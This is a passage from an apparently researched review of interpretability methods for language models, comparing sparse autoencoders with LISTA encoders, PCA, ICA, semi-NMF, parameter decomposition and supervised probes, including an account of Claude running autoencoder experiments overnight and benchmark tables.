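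The quality of the large dictionaries is less clear. Running SAEBench on models of this size was impractical because it requires so many activations, so Leask and colleagues presented three hand-picked latents instead. The labels can be misleading, since one of the three has a label that points to the word "a" but responds to offers of help with homework.

### LISTA, found and coded by Claude

In 2026 Chanin gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the *SynthSAEBench* data and a page of instructions, and told it to improve the scores. Claude worked in a loop, and in each round it chose an idea, wrote the code, trained an autoencoder in about 20 minutes and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally edited the list of ideas.

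By the next morning Claude had raised the best F1 score for detecting when features fire from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day to 0.97, about the same as classifiers trained directly on the correct answers. The match with the true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Claude had combined five changes:

- Training starts with more active latents and reduces the number gradually.
- In the Matryoshka loss, the smaller groups learn only from their own errors and that of the full autoencoder.
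- The Matryoshka groups follow how often latents fire, instead of a fixed order.
- The loss gives slightly more weight to activations that the autoencoder rebuilds badly.
- The encoder takes a LISTA step. After the usual pass, it runs the remaining error through the encoder matrix again and adds 0.3 times the result to the latents.

The first two were already options in Chanin's code. Claude found LISTA on its own in the 2010 paper and adapted it to BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. Chanin attributes a few percentage points of the improvement to this change.

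Chanin maintains one of the main libraries and had already added matching pursuit to it, but he had never heard of LISTA. That was the obstacle for him, and ready code for familiar architectures would not have helped. Once Claude had found the paper, writing the code took almost no human effort.

Autoencoders that used more than three solver steps, or separate matrices for each step, explained more variance but matched the true features less well. Matching pursuit had failed in the same way on the same data.

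The full improvement may well not carry over to language models. Claude chose its changes by their scores on a single artificial dataset, so some of them probably suit only that dataset. Chanin expects this too, and planned to build datasets with different properties. In his first attempts on a language model, the LISTA step seemed to break the autoencoder at a weight of 0.3, and at lower weights he could not tell its effect from noise.

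Bussmann had given agents running on Claude the same task two weeks earlier, and they found a different solution with an F1 of 0.989. Their method does not change training. After the encoder has run, it switches off each active latent whose removal would not make the reconstruction noticeably worse. Anyone could try this on published autoencoders without training new ones, but Bussmann had not yet tested it on a language model either.

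In the closest independent test, Nelson and colleagues compared their encoder, which takes five LISTA-like steps, with one-step encoders on both artificial data and Pythia-160M. They measured error and stability, which is how much two training runs agreed on which latents were active (1 in the table is perfect agreement). The one-step and five-step versions of their design both allow negative latent values and discourage overlap between columns that fire together.

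| Autoencoder | Error, artificial data | Stability, artificial data | Error, Pythia-160M | Stability, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| Their design, one step | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 |
| Their design, five steps | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, the extra steps made the autoencoder almost perfect. On Pythia-160M, they gave the lowest error but also the least stable latents. On SAEBench, the five-step version preserved the language model's predictions best but did worst on spurious correlation removal, and its sparse probing and targeted perturbation scores were within 0.001 of TopK's. Nelson and colleagues think the multistep encoder is hard to train well, but overfitting like that seen with matching pursuit would also be consistent with these results. In either case, the near-perfect result on artificial data was a poor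 guide to performance on a real model, which is a reason to be cautious about Claude's result too.

### Whether evaluation has become the bottleneck

Chanin estimates that properly testing one architecture change on language models can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing time. The scores are noisy, so a researcher has to train several autoencoders at several values of L0, and even then scores may improve on one test and get worse on another. An agent can write the code for a new encoder overnight, so small refinements such as a LISTA step are now harder to evaluate than to implement.

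Comparing dictionaries was arguably harder than implementing solvers even before AI could write the code. In 2024, Google DeepMind's team had a working solver and the skill to build more, but Smith lacked a good way to compare dictionaries, which held the team back. SAEBench partly solved that problem a year later.

Large differences can be detected with fewer trained autoencoders. A few were enough to show that matching pursuit had far more absorption than BatchTopK, and someone could have found this in 2024 by implementing the method and training autoencoders with it. Missing code and a lack of interest delayed the evaluation of classical solvers by perhaps a year or two, but the results gave most researchers little reason to switch.

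Careful evaluation also becomes more necessary when code is easy to produce. If an agent tries 40 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, about two will seem to work. Claude's own reports would not have been a sufficient check. In one round, a bug kept its new idea from running, and Claude was confident that the idea had failed until Chanin told it to look at the code.

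## Decompositions that do not use a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can also break up a language model's activity with methods that are neither autoencoders nor classical sparse coding solvers. Some have been in standard statistics packages for years, so they should be widely used if researchers mainly chose methods that were easy to run. Others are only a year or two old and were released with code. If few people use one of these methods, it may have lacked code or good results, or it may suit a different question.

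### Principal and independent components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. scikit-learn offered both long before 2023, and either takes only a few lines of code to run.

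Cunningham and colleagues compared PCA and ICA with their L1 autoencoders in 2023. On automated interpretability, autoencoder latents scored far higher than directions from either method in the early layers. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder's advantage was minimal. ICA converges slowly, so the team ran it on only about 4 million activations, and more data might have improved its results.

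A second test used sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", which the model has to complete with the right name. The team replaced some feature values with those from a sentence containing a different name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. In one layer of Pythia-410M, producing the same change took fewer and smaller edits with autoencoder latents than with PCA directions. An autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity.

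There was also a theoretical reason to expect PCA and ICA to do poorly. Neither can return more directions than an activation has dimensions, so neither can list all the features in superposition. For five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, PCA returns two perpendicular directions, at most one of which can line up with a feature. PCA is still useful for summarising the directions in which activations vary most.

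PCA is therefore a clear case against the idea that researchers used whatever had ready code. ICA is a less clear case, because nobody seems to have followed up its good result in the middle layers. Two years later, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) left out both methods on the grounds that earlier work had shown they were worse than autoencoders at changing a model's behaviour. But the cited experiments had tested PCA, not ICA. Researchers passed over ICA without much evidence, although it had code.

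### Nonnegative matrix factorisation

Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of activations as a set of directions multiplied by a set of weights, with no negative numbers in either. Because the terms can't cancel each other, the directions tend to represent parts that add up to the whole. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applied NMF to activations from 10,000 inputs to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The aim was to find structure without choosing chess concepts in advance. This gave interpretability researchers a working example of NMF two years before the first sparse autoencoders for language models.

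NMF doesn't suit most language model activations because they contain negative numbers, which a product of nonnegative matrices can't reproduce. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) gives this as the reason for using semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF), a version from 2010 that allows negative numbers in the directions but not in the weights. To find the weights for a new image, the method solves the same problem as ISTA, so semi-NMF is closely related to dictionary learning. It usually has far fewer directions than an autoencoder has latents, and it has no encoder.

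Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that contains its neurons. They put the neuron activations in a matrix $A$, with one column per token, and looked for

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \geq 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature made of neurons, and $Y$ records how strongly each token uses each feature. The algorithm alternates between two steps. With $Y$ fixed, it sets $Z$ to the ordinary least-squares solution, $AY^\top(YY^\top)^{-1}$. With $Z$ fixed, it multiplies each entry of $Y$ by a nonnegative factor, which keeps the entries from changing sign. It then keeps only the largest entries in each column of $Z$, so every feature is a small group of neurons.

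The team tested 100 to 400 features per layer on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. These features detected concepts in text about as well as public autoencoders did, and better than autoencoders with the same number of latents and the same training data. The team also tested steering, which means strengthening a feature to push the model's output towards a concept, using 100 features per layer on the two larger models. Semi-NMF steered better than both kinds of autoencoder in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions learned from labelled examples.

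These results are encouraging but don't show that semi-NMF could replace autoencoders. Shafran and colleagues compared their 100 features with 100 latents drawn at random from much larger public autoencoders, and a small set of features may cover broader concepts that are easier to steer with. Their comparison with autoencoders of equal size avoids this problem, but people rarely train autoencoders with 100 latents, so these may have been weak baselines. The team used fewer than 500 features and said that using more would need more engineering.

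Unlike most autoencoders, semi-NMF also identifies which neurons make up a feature. In GPT-2 Large, strengthening the neurons shared by all seven weekday features raised the model's scores for all seven names, while strengthening those found only in the Sunday feature raised the score for "Sunday" and lowered the other six.

Missing code is a more plausible obstacle for NMF than for PCA or ICA. scikit-learn's NMF rejects negative data, and among the shared autoencoder libraries only Overcomplete, which is meant for vision models, offers matrix factorisation. But the basic algorithm is short, and vision researchers had another reason to like NMF, since many image classifiers produce activations with no negative numbers. Shafran and colleagues released their code in 2025. More than a year later, the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes semi-NMF as competitive with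 autoencoders in small tests and says that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. The remaining obstacle is the lack of a version that can handle thousands of features, which takes more work to write than the basic algorithm.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition splits up a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It tries to separate the mechanisms that compute features, whereas a sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at a layer. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has learned that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but they expect a single direction in the space of all the weights to implement it. Removing that direction should change the model's output only when the output depends on the fact.

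Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the full list of weights $\theta$ as a sum of components $P_c$, each as long as $\theta$ itself. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta, \sum_c P_c\Big), \qquad D\big(f_\theta(x), f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big), \qquad \sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The first term makes the components add up to the original weights. The second term penalises any difference $D$ between the original output and the output produced using only $\kappa(x)$. To get $\kappa(x)$, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for an input $x$ and adds up only those. The third term keeps each active component simple. In this term, $s_c(x)$ is 1 for active components and 0 for the rest, and the $\lambda$ values are the singular values of a component's matrices, which are mostly zero when a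 matrix does something simple.

The method recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy models, one of which computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues released their code but said the method was suitable only for toy models. It needed extensive tuning and relied on gradients, which only roughly estimate what would happen if a component were missing. In the worst case, its memory use grows with the square of the number of weights, so a model with 67 million weights could require storing more than four quadrillion numbers.

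Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. A rank-one matrix is the product of a column and a row, so storing one piece of a 768 × 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million.

They also replaced the gradient estimates with a small network that predicts each piece's importance $g$ for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the piece by

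$$m = g + (1 - g)r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. The output should stay the same either way. The random scaling matters because pieces can cancel. If one adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting either one does, so the method should count both as important.

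The loss has four terms. One makes the pieces add up to the original weights, two penalise changes in the output (one when every layer is scaled at once, the other when layers are scaled one at a time), and the last penalises high importance values. The method worked on all the earlier toy models and on two harder ones where its predecessor had failed. Bushnaq and colleagues released a library. The remaining obstacles they named were unstable training on larger models and the lack of a general way to group pieces into whole mechanisms.

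### The first decomposition of a whole language model

The current successor is adversarial parameter decomposition, from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Its loss has five terms:

- Changes in the output when the method scales unimportant pieces at random.
- Changes in the output when an optimiser searches for the most damaging way to scale them.
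- The total importance of all pieces.
- An extra penalty on pieces that are important often, which encourages the method to split a piece that does two unrelated jobs.
- The difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces.

The team added the search for damaging combinations because random scaling had missed serious faults. When the team used random scaling alone, an optimiser could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that made the output worse than random.

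They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert between tokens and activations. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 were important for each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different sets of pieces. The last column shows how much of its original training the model had completed when it predicted equally well.

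| Pieces used | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces that the method marks as important leave out a good deal of what the model learned. The decomposition was also only partly robust to the search for damaging combinations. The output had changed moderately after 20 search steps, but after 160 it had little in common with the original.

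The main comparison was with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Bart Bussmann, a co-inventor of BatchTopK, trained them with that activation rule, so they were probably competent baselines. Parameter decomposition predicted text better at a given level of sparsity, and its pieces were about as interpretable once the team ignored those with very low importance. Its advantage in prediction disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objectives. The decomposition was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for each transcoder.

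The two methods differed more clearly when the team allowed more pieces. Larger transcoders used nearly all their extra latents, often by splitting broad features into narrower ones. The decomposition used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces whether its capacity was half or four times the standard amount. This stability would be an advantage if it holds in larger models, because researchers using autoencoders have to choose a dictionary size without knowing the right one.

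The method still takes a lot of computation and tuning. The network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, calculated from its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a new model usually requires adjusting six settings, three of them extensively. They name scale, robustness to damaging combinations and the lack of a good measure of simplicity as open problems.

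All three parameter decomposition papers came with code, so a lack of code can't explain why most researchers still use sparse autoencoders. Better explanations are that parameter decomposition is newer, needs a lot of compute and is difficult to train. Researchers can already download sparse autoencoders for models with billions of parameters, but the largest language model fully decomposed with the newer method so far has 67 million.

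### Probes and differences in means

Supervised methods start from a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A linear probe is a classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples. The difference-in-means method is simpler still. It subtracts the average activation of examples without the concept from the average of those with it:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

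This takes one line of code, and scikit-learn has long included the logistic regression that a probe needs.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts for each layer from published descriptions of the autoencoders' latents and had a language model write examples, with 144 per concept for training. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the output expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

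| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| Autoencoder latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference in means at both detection and steering, but poor latent descriptions caused much of the detection gap. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The detection task can't have been very hard, though, because simple word counts scored 0.914. Poor descriptions less easily explain the steering result, since choosing the latent with labels didn't improve it. Linear probes, which are also trained on labels, did even worse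 at steering, so labels alone don't guarantee a useful direction.

The steering result may have come partly from how the team chose and described latents. When *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label them, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that averaged 0.615 in the original tests. This shows that autoencoders contain better steering directions than *AxBench* found, but not that people can find them without labels.

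Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detection more thoroughly. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and for each task chose whichever of five ordinary types of classifier did best on validation data. They then added classifiers that use 16 or 128 autoencoder latents to the options and checked whether test results improved. On Gemma-2-9B, they chose an autoencoder classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly.

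The team had expected latents to help most when data were poor, but found no benefit on average with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Autoencoder classifiers also often performed worse on unfamiliar data. One latent identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not fire on its French translation.

The team tested eight sparse autoencoder architectures, from the original L1 autoencoder to Matryoshka, and the newer ones did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant amount. For detecting a known concept, the choice between an autoencoder and a simple probe matters more than the choice of autoencoder architecture. Two team members, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped invent several of those architectures, so they had little reason to want this result.

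### Whether ready autoencoders delayed these tests

The first autoencoders for language models appeared in 2023, and these two large comparisons came out in January and February 2025. The supervised methods needed almost no new code, so researchers could have run smaller comparisons much earlier. One possible reason they didn't is that autoencoder libraries made it easy to keep improving autoencoders and measuring how well they reconstructed activations.

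But the large tests probably happened sooner because trained autoencoders were already available. Both teams used Gemma Scope, which had been available only since the summer of 2024, and descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts information about published latents. Wu and colleagues say they preferred models that already had trained autoencoders because this reduced costs. Training their own autoencoders for two models would have taken far longer than computing differences in means.

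A lack of effort on the baselines better explains the delay. In 2024 Anthropic reported that autoencoder classifiers slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. It had used each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text, and built the baseline from the highest value of each entry of the raw activation, which makes a poor baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on latents from the last token alone beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the highest value across tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could also learn which tokens to use.

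People may still use autoencoders for convenience where a probe would do. Kantamneni and colleagues, who questioned the value of autoencoders, note that researchers could learn much the same things by studying where an ordinary classifier responds most strongly, but that the tools for interpreting latents already exist on Neuronpedia. Their 113 datasets are now part of SAEBench as the sae-probes test, which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found to be the most reliable.

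### Finding features that nobody has named

Defenders of autoencoders can reply that supervised methods can't discover unknown features. A probe for deception needs examples of deception, whereas an autoencoder may reveal features nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues accept that their supervised methods need a list of concepts in advance, though researchers can add new concepts later without retraining the old ones.

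Kantamneni and colleagues came across two small examples of such discovery. In a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent kept firing on ungrammatical sentences that had been labelled grammatical. In another dataset, a punctuation latent separated human writing from AI writing, because the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones often ended in a space. The team later found both problems with logistic regression too, but by then they knew what to look for, so this doesn't prove that they would have noticed either problem without the autoencoder.

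The reply is therefore a good reason to keep using some unsupervised method, but not necessarily an autoencoder, since semi-NMF, K-SVD and parameter decomposition don't need labelled concepts either. None of the tests of these methods measured how often they help researchers discover something new and true about a model, which is the ability the defence of autoencoders relies on.
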